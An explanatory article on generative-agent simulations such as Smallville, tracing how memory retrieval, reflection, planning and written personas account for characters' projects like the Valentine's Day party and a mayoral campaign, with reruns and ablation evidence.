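# Where the plans and projects of simulated language-model characters come from

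## How generative agents remember, reflect and plan

Generative agents are simulated characters whose words and actions come from a large language model. Each character has a running record of its experiences in plain English, and software feeds selected parts of that record back to the model whenever the character acts or speaks. Researchers have put such characters into small virtual towns and the game Minecraft, where the characters have held parties, run for office, traded goods and spread religions. Many accounts described this activity as spontaneous.

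A project is an aim that a character pursues across several actions and over hours or days of simulated time. It counts as self-initiated only if people did not supply the aim in a character description, starting memory, goal or instruction. Checking this requires some knowledge of how the simulation works, because an aim can enter it at several points and software can keep the aim going in several ways.

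### The Smallville simulation

Park, Morris and colleagues introduced the name and the basic design in *Generative Agents* (2023). They built Smallville, a town that looks like the computer game The Sims and has a café, a bar, a park, a school, a dormitory, houses and shops. Twenty-five characters lived there for two days of game time. All of them ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT, because OpenAI still offered programmers its stronger GPT-4 by invitation only. The run took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model fees.

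The researchers wrote one paragraph about each character's occupation and relationships. The software split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as a memory. John Lin, who works at the pharmacy counter, started the simulation with the memory that he and his colleague Tom Moreno like to discuss local politics. Two characters also started with a project, one to throw a Valentine's Day party and the other to run for mayor.

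Users could also intervene during a run. They could change the state of an object, such as setting a stove to "burning", or speak to a character as its "inner voice", which made the model more likely to treat the words as a command. When a user, as John's inner voice, told him that he was going to run for mayor too, John entered the race and told his wife and son.

### From prompt to action

A language model extends a piece of text, called the prompt. It computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model carries nothing over from one request to the next, so the prompt has to contain anything a character is to "know" about its past. Some of the Smallville prompts end with unfinished text for the model to continue. The prompt that produces a day's schedule for Eddy, John's son, ends with a line that introduces Eddy's plan,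 followed by the number 1, and the model continues from there.

The language model also affects how characters behave. Developers had trained gpt-3.5-turbo further to follow requests helpfully, a process called instruction tuning. Park and colleagues suspected that this training led characters to greet their spouses formally and agree to nearly everything others suggested.

The simulation runs the same loop at every time step. First, the game server sends each character's memory a short statement about every person and object within visual range. The software adds these observations to the memory stream, a list of plain-language entries marked with the times they were created and last accessed. Most of a memory stream consists of routine and sometimes repeated observations. Park (2024), in the lecture slides *Architecting Generative Agents*, shows an excerpt from the stream of Isabella, who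 works at the café. At 22:48:20 on 13 February, Maria is chatting with Klaus, a chair is empty and Giorgio is playing the piano. The piano entry appears three times.

Next the software searches the stream for entries relevant to the situation and includes them in a prompt for the model to decide whether the character should continue with its existing plan or react. The character usually continues. For example, a painter who "observes" an easel keeps painting. In one case that Park and colleagues describe in full, John has come home early, at 4:56 pm, and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The software runs one search for John's relationship with Eddy and another for anything connected with what Eddy is doing. The model condenses the results into a few sentences: Eddy is John's son, he is working on a music composition for a class, and he likes to walk when he thinks about music. When prompted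 to decide whether John should react, the model outputs that he could ask Eddy about the composition. The software then rewrites John's plan from that moment and generates the conversation one line at a time.

Finally, the system carries out the chosen action in the game world. The model picks a location from the places the character has seen, and ordinary path-finding code moves the character there. The model is then prompted again to generate the new state of any object involved. If Isabella makes an espresso, the coffee machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". Nearby characters receive this change as an observation in the next step.

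### The retrieval score

The search step matters a great deal for projects because an aim that never reaches the prompt cannot affect what the model writes. The full memory stream was too long for the prompt, and Park and colleagues found that summarising all of it worked badly. When the model worked from a summary of all her memories, Isabella gave a bland answer about collaboration and cleanliness to a question about what she was passionate about. With selected memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events.

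The selection rests on a score with three parts.

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed factor, 0.99, for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The model assigns it once, when the memory enters the stream, on a scale that runs from brushing teeth to a break-up or a college acceptance. Cleaning a room got a 2, asking a crush on a date an 8.
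- Relevance measures closeness in meaning to the current situation. The software turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For lists u and v that is u · v / (|u| |v|).

The three parts come in different units, so the software rescales each to run from 0 to 1 across all the memories, using (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum). It then adds them with equal weights:

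score = recency + importance + relevance

The highest-scoring memories go into the prompt, as many as fit.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects an intention. Suppose Maria asks Isabella what is happening at the café this week, and Isabella's stream holds only four memories.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Raw recency | Importance | Cosine similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
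| Isabella intends to hold a party | 24 | 0.786 | 8 | 0.60 | 2.45 |
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 2 | 0.980 | 3 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.990 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.14 |
| Isabella is setting out the pastries | 48 | 0.617 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

After a day without use, the intention still has a raw recency of 0.79. With an hourly decay factor of 0.995 instead of 0.99, it would be 0.89. Rescaling lowers the intention's recency more than the decay did, to (0.786 − 0.617) / (0.990 − 0.617), or 0.45. The intention still ranks first because of its importance and relevance.

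Suppose the prompt has room for two memories. The party and the chemistry test go in, and the time since each was last retrieved resets to zero. If Maria asks the same thing an hour later, the party intention scores the maximum on all three parts, for a total of 3.00. The earlier lookup alone has widened its lead over the chemistry test from 0.44 to 0.96, so an aim that is retrieved often stays easy to retrieve.

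The retrieval formula does not distinguish aims from other entries. It scores an intention the same way as an observation that the refrigerator is empty, so the intention can fail to be retrieved. When an interviewer asked the painter Rajiv Patel about the local election, he said he had not been following it closely, even though his memory stream contained news of a candidate.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use the score, though *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes growing interest in systems that compose new memories on demand instead of looking up old ones. The software library LangChain offers a simplified version without the importance term. Its guide, *How to use a time-weighted vector store retriever*, explains that the retriever measures time from when an item was last accessed, which keeps frequently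 accessed items "fresh".

Equal weighting was a design choice, and *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) uses different weights. It adapts the score to agents that write code, with weights of 0.5 for recency, 3 for relevance and 2 for importance. Recency then supplies at most an eleventh of the total, compared with a third in Smallville, so being looked up recently helps a memory much less. The same paper describes a flaw in the access clock used in its earlier experiments, which counted an item's automatic inclusion in the prompt as an access even if the agent didn't need the item. Smallville's clock seems open to the same objection, because it records that the software showed the model an aim, which is weaker evidence than the model having acted on it.

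An aim can also reach the model without competing for retrieval each time, through the paragraph-long character summary that opens many Smallville prompts. The software assembles this summary from the character's name, age and traits, plus the results of searches for core characteristics, current daily occupation, and feelings about recent progress in life. Because the software refreshes the summary only at intervals, an aim included in it is in front of the model at almost every decision, whatever its retrieval score at the time.

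### Reflection and planning

During reflection, the model draws general conclusions from a character's recent memories. This happened two or three times per game day, whenever enough important events had accumulated. A typical conclusion is that Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The software stores these conclusions in the memory stream alongside ordinary observations, so they can appear in later prompts and be used in later reflections. Mistakes can recur in the same way, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) identifies self-reinforcing error as the central risk of memory systems that reflect.

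The agents need plans because a model that is only asked what to do now will repeat itself. Without a plan, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. So at the start of each day, the model uses the character summary and a summary of the previous day to write a schedule of five to eight entries, which it later splits into smaller actions. The plans are also stored in the memory stream. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, highlights how retrieved reflections shape the next day's plan, so that past experience structures future behaviour.

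### Three questions about a project

Verbs like "plan", "decide" and "invite" are hard to avoid when describing these characters, but they suggest more than the researchers claimed. Park and colleagues say in a footnote that they use such phrases as shorthand, for readability. They compare the characters to animated Disney figures, whose behaviour makes them believable, and add that the behaviours "do not imply genuine agency". One can still ask three questions about what produced a given project: where the aim came from, what kept it going, and who turned it into action.

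Eddy appears on screen to be devoted to his musical composition, and this behavior has three separate sources. His planning prompt already contains the aim, since it describes him as working on a piece for his class and wanting to spend more hours on it. Software kept the aim going by storing it, looking it up and writing it into a four-hour block of the afternoon. The language model turned it into action by filling that block with brainstorming, a snack and a walk.

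Much of the disagreement over Smallville comes from treating these questions as one. *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, a 2023 article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), quotes Park as saying of the town's social life, "We didn't design anything at a societal level." It also describes the characters as acting in line with their "prescribed biographies". Both statements can be true, because Park is talking about how the characters' actions combined, while the biographies concern what each character started with.

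Five explanations of the characters' projects are in circulation, and they can be put briefly.

- Memory and interaction produced them: characters recalled what had happened, told each other about it and built on it. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) leans this way when it cites Smallville for agents that "sustain goals across days".
- The written personas and goals supplied the aims, and the simulation carried out what its designers had put in.
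- The planning procedure gave passing ideas their staying power, by turning them into schedules that the software then followed.
- The model was completing a familiar story, because its training text is full of small towns where people hold parties and run for mayor.
- Real initiative needs engineered drives, numerical needs or emotions such as hunger that change over time and push a character to act, and without them a character only executes or responds.

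Several of these explanations can hold at once, since a persona may supply an aim that the planner then maintains. But they imply different results when someone changes the system. If the personas supplied the aims, characters with blank descriptions should have few distinctive projects. If the model was completing a familiar story, much the same projects should appear in quite different characters, as long as the setting stays recognisable. Removing the planner should leave the aims in place but make the actions that serve them less coordinated, and erasing the memory stream should stop projects from passing between characters.

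## The view that memory and interaction produced the activity: the Valentine's Day party and the mayoral campaign

Park and colleagues explain Smallville's social life by what the characters remembered and told one another. They call the group activities emergent, meaning that they arose from interactions between characters and nobody had specified them. Their two main examples are a Valentine's Day party and a campaign for mayor. The designers supplied both aims at the start, so the argument for emergence concerns what happened after that.

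### The argument from the missing script

In most video games, programmers decide in advance what each character can do. A common method is the finite-state machine, a set of states such as "patrolling" and "fleeing" with rules for switching between them. Such a character cannot carry out a procedure that the programmers left out. Older research projects gave game characters memories and a cycle of perceiving, planning and acting, much as Smallville does, but people still had to write the procedures by hand.

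Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party and did not script the rest. The same general software that handled her breakfast and her shift at the café also handled the invitations. To put such a party into a game of this kind, a developer would otherwise have to script tens of characters, specifying who invites whom, what the guests reply, and when each of them leaves for the café.

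They also stress how easily the party could have failed. Isabella's intention had to be in the prompt when she met a customer, and the model had to turn it into an invitation. Later, the retrieval step had to find the customer's memory of that invitation among many routine entries, and the model had to choose the party over whatever else the customer was doing that evening. The design guaranteed none of these steps, and each guest's attendance depended on all of them.

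Park made a more modest version of the claim to Stanford HAI, comparing the town's social behaviour to a domino effect in which believable individuals should add up to a believable group. He was not surprised by the group behaviour, but he was surprised that single characters could act like people at all. On this reading, calling the behaviour "emergent" does not imply anything about where Isabella's wish for a party came from.

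### The party

Isabella began the run intending to plan a Valentine's Day party at her workplace, Hobbs Cafe, from 5 to 7 pm on 14 February. On the 13th she invited friends and customers when she met them, at the cafe and elsewhere. She gathered materials and spent the afternoon decorating. Maria Lopez, a student, regular customer and close friend, came in and agreed to help when Isabella asked her.

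Maria's character description gave her a crush on Klaus Mueller, the sociology student. That night she invited him to join her at the party, and he accepted. The next day five guests, including Maria and Klaus, arrived at the café at 5 pm.

After the two game days, Park and colleagues asked all 25 characters whether they knew there was a Valentine's Day party. A model trained to be agreeable might well say yes to such a leading question, so the researchers searched the memory stream of each character who said yes for a conversation in which the character had heard the news, and found one every time. The number of characters who knew about the party had risen from one to 13, counting Isabella.

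That left 12 invited characters, of whom five came. When the researchers interviewed the seven who stayed away, three cited conflicts, including the painter Rajiv Patel, who was too busy with his upcoming show. The other four expressed interest in the party but had made no plan to go, so hearing about it and being interested were not always enough to produce a plan.

John Lin's colleague Tom Moreno said he was not sure whether there was a party, but he remembered that he needed to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at the party, "if one is happening". The software had retrieved his memory of their plan to talk but not his memory of hearing about the party.

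This mistake is good evidence for the memory account. A scripted guest would not know only half of an invitation, and a model improvising from general knowledge of Valentine's Day would have no reason to bring up the election. Tom's answer makes sense only if the content came from a record of earlier conversations and the search returned just part of that record.

The researchers also measured how many characters got to know each other. They asked each character about every other, at the start and again at the end, and counted a pair as connected if each knew of the other. The density of the network is the number of connected pairs divided by the number of possible pairs:

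density = 2E / (V(V − 1))

With 25 characters, there are 300 possible pairs. Density, the share of those pairs that were connected, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 pairs to about 222. Only 6 of 453 answers about other characters were invented.

Some of the new acquaintances remembered what they had learned about each other. Sam Moore met Latoya Williams for the first time on a walk in the park, where she told him that she was taking photographs for a project. When they met again, he asked her how the project was going. But the measure counts any two characters who know of each other, so a steep rise is to be expected in a small town where characters readily start conversations. The rise shows that information could spread by many routes, which the party needed.

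### The campaign

Sam began the run as a candidate for mayor. He told Tom about it at the grocery store, saying that he had been involved in local politics for years and wanted to bring in new ideas. Later that day Tom discussed Sam's chances with John, who had heard the news from someone else, and both were favourable. Park and colleagues write that the candidacy became "the talk of the town", with some characters supporting Sam and others undecided. By the end of the run, eight of the 25 characters, including Sam, knew about his candidacy.

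The characters' remarks about Sam's campaign are hard to reconcile. Tom told John that Sam had been working hard in the community and would get a lot of support, but he told Isabella that he disliked Sam and thought him out of touch with the community. John told a user posing as a reporter that he, Tom and their neighbour Yuriko had all agreed to vote for Sam. The researchers do not give the order of these excerpts, so Tom may have changed his mind, or the excerpts may come from different runs. Isabella said that Sam would make an announcement the next day, although she and Sam had not discussed one.

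John's candidacy, which a user had ordered by speaking as his "inner voice", did not affect these figures, because the news about Sam and the party spread without user intervention.

The mayoral campaign that Park and colleagues describe consisted of conversations about a candidacy. They report no vote or result. The simulation ran for only two days, and the characters still spoke of the election as upcoming.

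The campaign may have turned out differently from the party because of what the designers put into the two aims. Isabella's intention included a place and a time within the two simulated days, so anyone who heard about it could schedule it. Sam's candidacy gave those who heard about it nothing to do at any particular hour. Two cases cannot establish this explanation, but it would account for why Isabella's aim ended in a gathering and Sam's in talk.

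### What the designers supplied

The table separates what people put into the simulation from what happened during the run.

| Element | Where it came from | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of a party | Seed | Isabella's intention at the start |
| Date, time and place | Seed | 14 February, 5 to 7 pm, at Hobbs Cafe |
| Invitations | Run | Isabella invited people as she met them, and others passed on the news |
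| Decorating | Run | Isabella started it and asked Maria to help |
| Maria's crush on Klaus | Seed | Part of Maria's character description |
| Maria's invitation to Klaus | Run, building on two seeds | It needed both the crush and the party |
| Attendance | Run | Five of the 12 invited characters came |
| Sam's candidacy | Seed | Sam alone knew about it at the start |
| Talk about Sam | Run | Seven other characters heard the news |
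| John's rival candidacy | User command | A separate demonstration |

The designers wrote the aims behind both the party and the candidacy, so neither was self-initiated. The model added decorating as a step toward Isabella's aim. The guests acquired an aim they did not start with, but it came from Isabella, directly or through someone else, and hers came from the designers.

Maria's invitation to Klaus comes closest to a project of a character's own. No seed included asking him out, and she had to connect the crush in her description with the party she had learned about during the run. But asking him along is the obvious continuation for a language model given a young woman with a secret crush and an invitation to a Valentine's Day party. The date also involved little more than a question, a reply and a shared arrival.

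In their abstract, Park and colleagues write that everything started with "only a single user-specified notion", the party, and that the characters went on to ask each other out on dates, among other things. The body of the paper describes only one date. There, they also name two things that the user set for this scenario, Isabella's intention to throw the party and Maria's crush. The single notion in the abstract therefore accounts for the party but not for the date, which also needed the crush. Counting Sam's candidacy for mayor, the user set three starting points across the two events.

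Retellings made the story tidier. PC Gamer's *The lead researcher behind those Sims-like 'generative agents'* repeated the claim about a single notion and reported that the invitees arrived at the correct time, although seven of the 12 did not come. The same article sensibly noted that the result would have looked entirely different if Isabella had started out wanting to punch everyone in town. Stanford HAI stated plainly that the researchers had suggested the party to one character, and said that "many" of the people she invited turned up.

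Some later research omits the seed altogether. In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) write that the original event began with Isabella, who "decided to host a Valentine's Day party". This sentence makes no false claim about the simulation, but a reader who knew only this sentence would conclude that the party was her idea.

### Running the party again

A single run cannot show whether the party was a likely result of its seeds or a lucky one. Choi and colleagues provide some evidence, because they ran an adapted Smallville several times to study how characters respond to news of a disease. They used a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had it reason step by step before most of its outputs. They also changed how conversations begin. The model scored each encounter from 0 to 10, and the software converted the score into a probability, so a 7 gave a 70% chance of a conversation.

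They also made the model answer in a fixed format because, without one, it often produced unusable output and the software fell back on hard-coded options, such as a visit to the park. A character's unexpected trip in a system like this can therefore be a default that a programmer wrote, which bears on the claim that nobody scripted the characters' behaviour.

The party took place in all three ordinary runs. It drew 8, 6 and 8 guests, and 13, 12 and 13 characters knew about it five minutes before it started. The guest count included anyone other than Isabella who was in the café between 5 and 7 pm, so it could include passing customers, but the average stay was 80 minutes. Once Isabella intends to hold a party, software of this kind repeatedly produces one of roughly the same size, even with a different model.

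The guest lists are more revealing than the totals. Five characters came in all three ordinary runs: Maria, Klaus, Sam, the student Ayesha Khan, and Giorgio Rossi. If each run had drawn its guests at random from the other 24 characters, the expected number attending all three would be

24 × (8/24) × (6/24) × (8/24) ≈ 0.7

Much of the guest list was therefore probably determined by what stayed the same between runs, such as the characters' descriptions, acquaintances and daily routines. The remaining guests varied from run to run, as did Isabella's helpers. Maria helped in the original simulation, Sam and Klaus were due to help set up in one rerun, and Sam alone was due to help in another.

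The flu experiment tested whether the seed determined the outcome. Choi and colleagues took each town at the end of 13 February and continued it in two versions. In one, the characters read a news article about a swine flu epidemic before going to bed. In the other, they planned the next day without reading it.

| | Ordinary runs | Runs with flu news |
|---|---|---|
| Characters who knew of the party | 13, 12, 13 | 13, 8, 11 |
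| Characters who came to the café | 8, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Party held | All three | One of three |

Isabella postponed the party in two of the three flu runs. In one, she planned to spend the day telling her regular customers about the postponement in person, and in the other, to visit a health clinic for advice. The café was empty even though most of the characters who would have attended still knew about the party. In interviews they said they had stayed away to avoid infection.

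For one of the three towns, the researchers also ran a version with an article about type 2 diabetes, which is not infectious. Isabella planned to use the party to raise awareness of diabetes. Seven guests came, all of whom also attended the party in the ordinary version of the same run.

These results support Park and colleagues on an important point, that the seed did not determine what happened. An experience late in the run could override an intention that had been in Isabella's memory from the start, whereas a conventionally scripted party would have gone ahead regardless. No designer wrote the postponement, the round of customers or the diabetes campaign.

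They were also responses to something the designers wrote. In the flu prompt, the designers instructed the model to consider how the news might affect the character's behaviour and social interactions, and added that a few neighbours had seemed unwell lately. Isabella's caution is therefore not very surprising. The experiment shows that the characters could revise a project in light of new information, but in each case the designers supplied that information.

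### How much machinery the totals require

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, tried to reproduce the party's best-known figures, 13 informed and 5 attending, with far simpler characters. Itkin repeatedly asked a language model, DeepSeek, to decide whether to pass on an invitation and whether to attend a party, then fitted two formulas to the answers. One gives the probability that a character tells an acquaintance, which rises with the closeness of the relationship, and the other gives the probability that an informed character attends.

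The simulation then ran on those formulas alone. Its characters remembered whether someone had told them about the party, but they had no memory stream to search, no reflections and no daily schedule. With about six acquaintances per character, an average of 11.4 characters heard about the party and 4.5 attended. When Itkin let every informed character talk to everyone else, all 25 heard about it.

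The match depends on a guess about how many acquaintances each character had, because Itkin did not have the original network of relationships. With four acquaintances each, the news reached about 7 characters, and with ten it reached about 19. Itkin therefore calls the result semi-quantitative.

Park and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. A starting density of 0.167 means that each character knew about 0.167 × 24 = 4 others on average, and at that level the simple model falls well short of 13. However, Itkin's network stays fixed, while the characters in Smallville kept meeting new people and by the end knew nearly 18 others each. In the reruns, characters started with seven or eight acquaintances on average, according to the table of relationships that Choi and colleagues published, which is close to what Itkin assumed.

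So the totals are fairly weak evidence about the software. A rule for passing on news and a plausible set of friendships nearly reproduce them, and adjusting the friendships could bring the match closer. Memory is still relevant, since even Itkin's characters must remember the invitation. But attributing the party to reflection or planning requires evidence other than the number of guests.

### The ablation study

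Park and colleagues tested the parts of their software with an ablation study, which removes components from a system to find out what each contributes. The study used interviews with characters at the end of a two-day run.

The interview had five groups of questions. The first asked characters to introduce themselves, the second tested their memory ("Who is running for mayor?"), and the third asked about their plans ("What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?"). The fourth asked how they would react to sudden events, such as a burning breakfast. The fifth asked for judgements that draw on experience, such as which recent acquaintance they would like to spend time with.

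Four versions of the software answered questions as each character. The full version could use the character's observations, plans and reflections, and the others lacked some or all of these. For a human comparison, crowdworkers watched a replay of the character's life and wrote answers in the character's place. 100 evaluators ranked the answers by believability. Each evaluator watched the replay of one character, could read that character's whole memory stream, and judged the answers to one question from each group.

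The researchers converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method for rating video-game players by their results against one another. The last column of the table gives the scores as probabilities of winning. It assumes TrueSkill's default settings, under which a side rated d points higher than its opponent wins with a probability of about Φ(d / 5.89), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

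| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating | Estimated chance that the full version ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 29.89 | – |
| No reflection | 26.88 | 70% |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 88% |
| No observation, reflection or planning | 21.21 | 93% |

Every difference between conditions was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory at all. Removing reflection lowered the score by 3.01 points, removing planning as well lowered it by another 1.24, and then removing observations lowered it by 4.43, the largest single drop. No version kept reflection but lacked planning, so the small figure for planning may partly result from its place in the sequence.

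At least for interview answers, the study supports the conclusion in Park and colleagues' abstract that all three components contribute to believable behaviour. It cannot show what caused the party, because the evaluators judged whether an answer sounded right for the character and did not count invitations or guests. A character can describe a plan believably without carrying it out. Four characters came close to this when they expressed interest in the party but did not attend.

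A bigger problem is that the researchers switched components off only for the interview. Every version answered as a character that had already spent two days running on the full software, including planning and reflection. When the version without planning answered a question about the Valentine's Day party, the party had already taken place, and planning may have helped bring it about.

Park and colleagues explain that they did not rerun the town for each version because the runs would have drifted into different states, making the interview answers hard to compare. They add that their method probably understates the differences between versions, because weaker software would also have made the characters act differently during the run.

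That may be true of believability, but removing planning could have either raised or lowered attendance at the party. Without it, Isabella might have forgotten to decorate, and guests might have turned up at the wrong time. But Rajiv stayed away because of his work, and the four who liked the idea of the party did not have it in their plans for the day. With emptier schedules, more characters might have gone to the café.

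To find out what caused the party, one would measure the divergence that the researchers avoided. Choi and colleagues' design, in which they changed the news, suggests how. One could copy the town at a chosen moment, change one thing in one of the copies, and average the results over several pairs. Switching off the planner in one copy from the morning of 13 February, while leaving Isabella's intention in place, would show how much planning raised or lowered the number of guests at the café.

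## The view that written personas supplied the aims

Isabella's plan for a party and Sam's candidacy were in the characters' memories before the simulation started. According to the persona view, most of what the characters pursued likewise came from what people had written about them. A character keeps working on a project because its human-written description already mentions the project, and the software repeatedly includes that description in the model's prompt.

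Klaus Mueller, the sociology student, fits this view well. Park and colleagues publish his answers to 25 interview questions, and nine of the answers mention his own research. His paper on gentrification comes up when he describes his occupation, his interests and his typical weekday. He expects to be working on it at 6 pm, and probably at 10 pm too. After two days of conversation with other characters, he had plenty to talk about but had not taken up a competing project.

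### From description to prompt

John Lin's is the only character description that Park and colleagues print in full. The software splits it at the semicolons into ten memories, nine of which concern people he knows. The tenth describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who is always looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get medication. This is a kind of aim, but it has no first step or end point. On the day the researchers trace in detail, John opens the pharmacy counter by 9 am and does nothing special about medication. His one large project, running for mayor, came from a user's command. A single day is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect under the persona view for a character whose description contains no definite project.

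These memories reach later prompts mainly through the character summary, which the software assembles from three searches of the memory stream. Park and colleagues show part of the process for Eddy, the music student. The search for his core characteristics returned a statement that he was working on a new composition, but the model left this out when it condensed the results, keeping only his studies and his love of exploring musical styles. Eddy's planning prompt still mentions the composition twice, probably because the other two searches, for his current occupation and his feelings about his progress, also returned it.

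The prompts for planning, reacting, speaking and choosing a location begin with the summary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which includes a course exercise on generative agents, states that every prompt contains the character's description. This is slightly too strong for the original system, where the prompt that rates a memory's importance, for example, contains only the rating scale and the memory.

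### Isabella's persona record

Hu, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2025), in the tutorial *Hands-on LLM-based Agents*, print a persona record for Isabella that divides her description into fields.

| Field | Isabella's entry | Does it state a project? |
|---|---|---|
| Innate traits | Friendly, outgoing, hospitable | No |
| Learned traits | Owns Hobbs Cafe and loves to make people feel welcome | No, only a general inclination |
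| Current state | Excited that the day of the Valentine's Day party has come, and confident of its success | Yes |
| Lifestyle | Goes to bed around 11 pm and gets up around 6 am | No |

The innate traits explain very little about the characters' projects. Eddy's planning prompt lists the same three traits as Isabella's, in the same order, yet he composes music and she organises a party. Only the current-state field names her project outright.

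In the tutorial's example, this field goes into the prompt for Isabella's daily schedule, and the model schedules her to review the final details of the party at 7 am. The field also goes into the prompt that condenses her conversation with another character, Francisco Lopez, into one sentence for her memory. Her current project can therefore influence what she later "remembers" of a conversation as well as what she plans.

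The entry begins "Today is the day!", which is true only on 14 February, whereas Isabella started the original simulation with a party still to plan. This suggests that the software rewrites the field as the days pass, though the wording alone cannot show whether it does so daily. If it does, the field soon stops being purely human-written. Anyone checking whether a project was self-initiated would need the record from before the run, because a later version could contain aims the character picked up during it.

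Other simulations write aims into their characters even more directly. *Humanoid Agents* (2023), which builds on the Smallville design, gives each character an example day plan at the start. Each of the 80 civilians in *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* (2025) has a field for motivations and goals. One of them, a mathematics teacher named Robert Chen, starts with the goal of helping students develop logical thinking. *MicroVerse* (2026) gives each character two profiles containing goals and shows the model both at every decision. One profile is fixed, and the model may revise the other during reflection.

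### Comparing the projects with the descriptions

The next table lists some of the characters' activities next to the closest text that people or the setup supplied. Alice Wilson comes from *Reimagining Generative Agents*, a master's thesis in which Jeong (2024) rebuilt the Smallville software for a three-dimensional world.

| Character | Activity | Closest supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Isabella | Valentine's Day party | Names the party |
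| Sam | Candidacy for mayor | Names the candidacy |
| John | Rival candidacy | A user's command; his description says only that he likes discussing local politics |
| Alice | Summary of ideas for a coding project | Says that she is passionate about technology and coding |
| Isabella | Interest in literature | None; other characters' suggestions shaped it |
| Klaus | Plan to exchange research tips over lunch | None that specifies the lunch; it came out of conversations |

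Alice's case is more interesting than the party because her starting text gives her an interest but no specific project. A language model wrote that text from Jeong's rough notes. During the run, Alice changed her plans to work on coding projects, and later prepared a summary of project ideas and ways to implement them. The persona made a coding project likely, but the specific project came from the run.

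The activities that don't correspond to anything in the characters' descriptions are minor. For example, other characters suggested that Isabella include a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event in her party. She rarely said no, and later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature.

Klaus picked up interests in much the same way. When an interviewer asked what inspired him, he named local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature. These were unusual interests for a sociology student but typical of his neighbours' concerns. He also mentioned Abigail's art project and Jennifer Moore's passion for art, and connected them to gentrification. His evening plans were still about his paper. In these two characters, conversation changed what they said they cared about more visibly than how they spent their time.

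### Do personas fade as experience accumulates?

Park and colleagues answer the persona view by calling the memories taken from a description "initial starting points". They expect a character's summary and behaviour to change as new records enter the memory stream. Isabella's interest in literature is an example of such a change.

But the retrieval method probably slows the process. When the software refreshes a summary, it searches the stream for the character's core characteristics, and a sentence from the original description will often match that search better than hundreds of observations about refrigerators and chairs. Each retrieval also makes that sentence easier to retrieve the next time. Displacing it takes new memories about what the character is like or what it is doing, which reflection can supply but routine observations mostly cannot.

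In some later designs, the written persona has less chance to fade. Jeong's system keeps the seed information constant as memories accumulate. In *MicroVerse*, the fixed profile stays in the decision prompt no matter how much the character has experienced.

Researchers can measure the influence of persona and memory separately by giving one character another's memories. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with two agents, one with an authoritarian persona and one with a persona labelled "Nemotron". The experiment used saved snapshots of both agents and combined each persona with each memory store, giving two original agents and two hybrids. It left out the first snapshot, when the memories were still empty.

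The hybrid with a different persona but the same memories differed from the original authoritarian agent by 0.221 ± 0.080 on the study's measure, and the hybrid with the same persona but different memories differed by 0.239 ± 0.058. Each comparison used nine snapshots. Both differences were statistically significant, but they are too close to show whether changing the persona or changing the memories had the larger effect.

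In the experiment, accumulated memory mattered about as much as the persona. This result fits poorly with any account that relies on personas alone, and equally poorly with the idea that experience soon outweighs the persona. However, the experiment involved only one pair of agents, and it measured differences between them without tracing any particular project to its source.

### Experiments that remove personas

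Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, removed parts of the personas in a simulated social network like Twitter. They ran each version ten times, with 500 agents and 5,000 steps per run, using OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The personas came from answers to a survey of American voters. A typical persona gave a person's age, job, hobbies, party and 2020 vote, and listed people and groups she loved or hated.

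At each step, an agent read ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. If it reposted one, it then read the original author's biography and decided whether to follow them. The researchers first removed the love and hate lists, then also party identity, and finally the past vote. They did this once in the public biographies only, and once in both the biographies and the private personas.

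They measured political separation with the E-I index, which compares links between the parties (EL) with links inside each party (IL):

E-I = (EL − IL) / (EL + IL)

A value of −1 means that nobody follows anyone from the other party. If a fifth of the links cross party lines, the index is −0.6.

Changing the public biographies made no significant difference. Removing the love and hate lists and party identity from the private personas significantly increased the links between parties, and removing the past vote strengthened the trend. With full personas, the agents formed almost no such links, whereas Michailidis and Santos cite a real-world figure of 20 to 33% for following across party lines on Twitter. They conclude that the model treats statements in a persona as instructions.

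No persona included an instruction to follow only the agent's own side. The model inferred this behaviour from statements about identity, so a persona can influence behaviour that it doesn't describe. This helps the persona view explain cases like Alice's, where the supplied text includes an interest but no project. It also makes the view harder to refute, because almost any activity can be attributed to some trait.

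Evidence on daily activities is more mixed. *CitySim* (2025), a simulation of city life, removed the module that gave its agents different demographic and psychological profiles. All its performance measures fell sharply, and the agents converged on bland, uniform behaviour. As the persona view predicts, removing the module for long-term goals did less damage, mostly to conversations and movement around the city.

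*Is this machine playing?* (2026) found that removing agents' written personas did not clearly change the range of activities they took up. The agents were built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and placed on a simulated island. Five of them ran again for 30 hours without their persona file and with system instructions cut down to little more than the location of their files and a link to the skills they needed. The world and the memory files were the same as before, so these may have been enough to suggest things to do.

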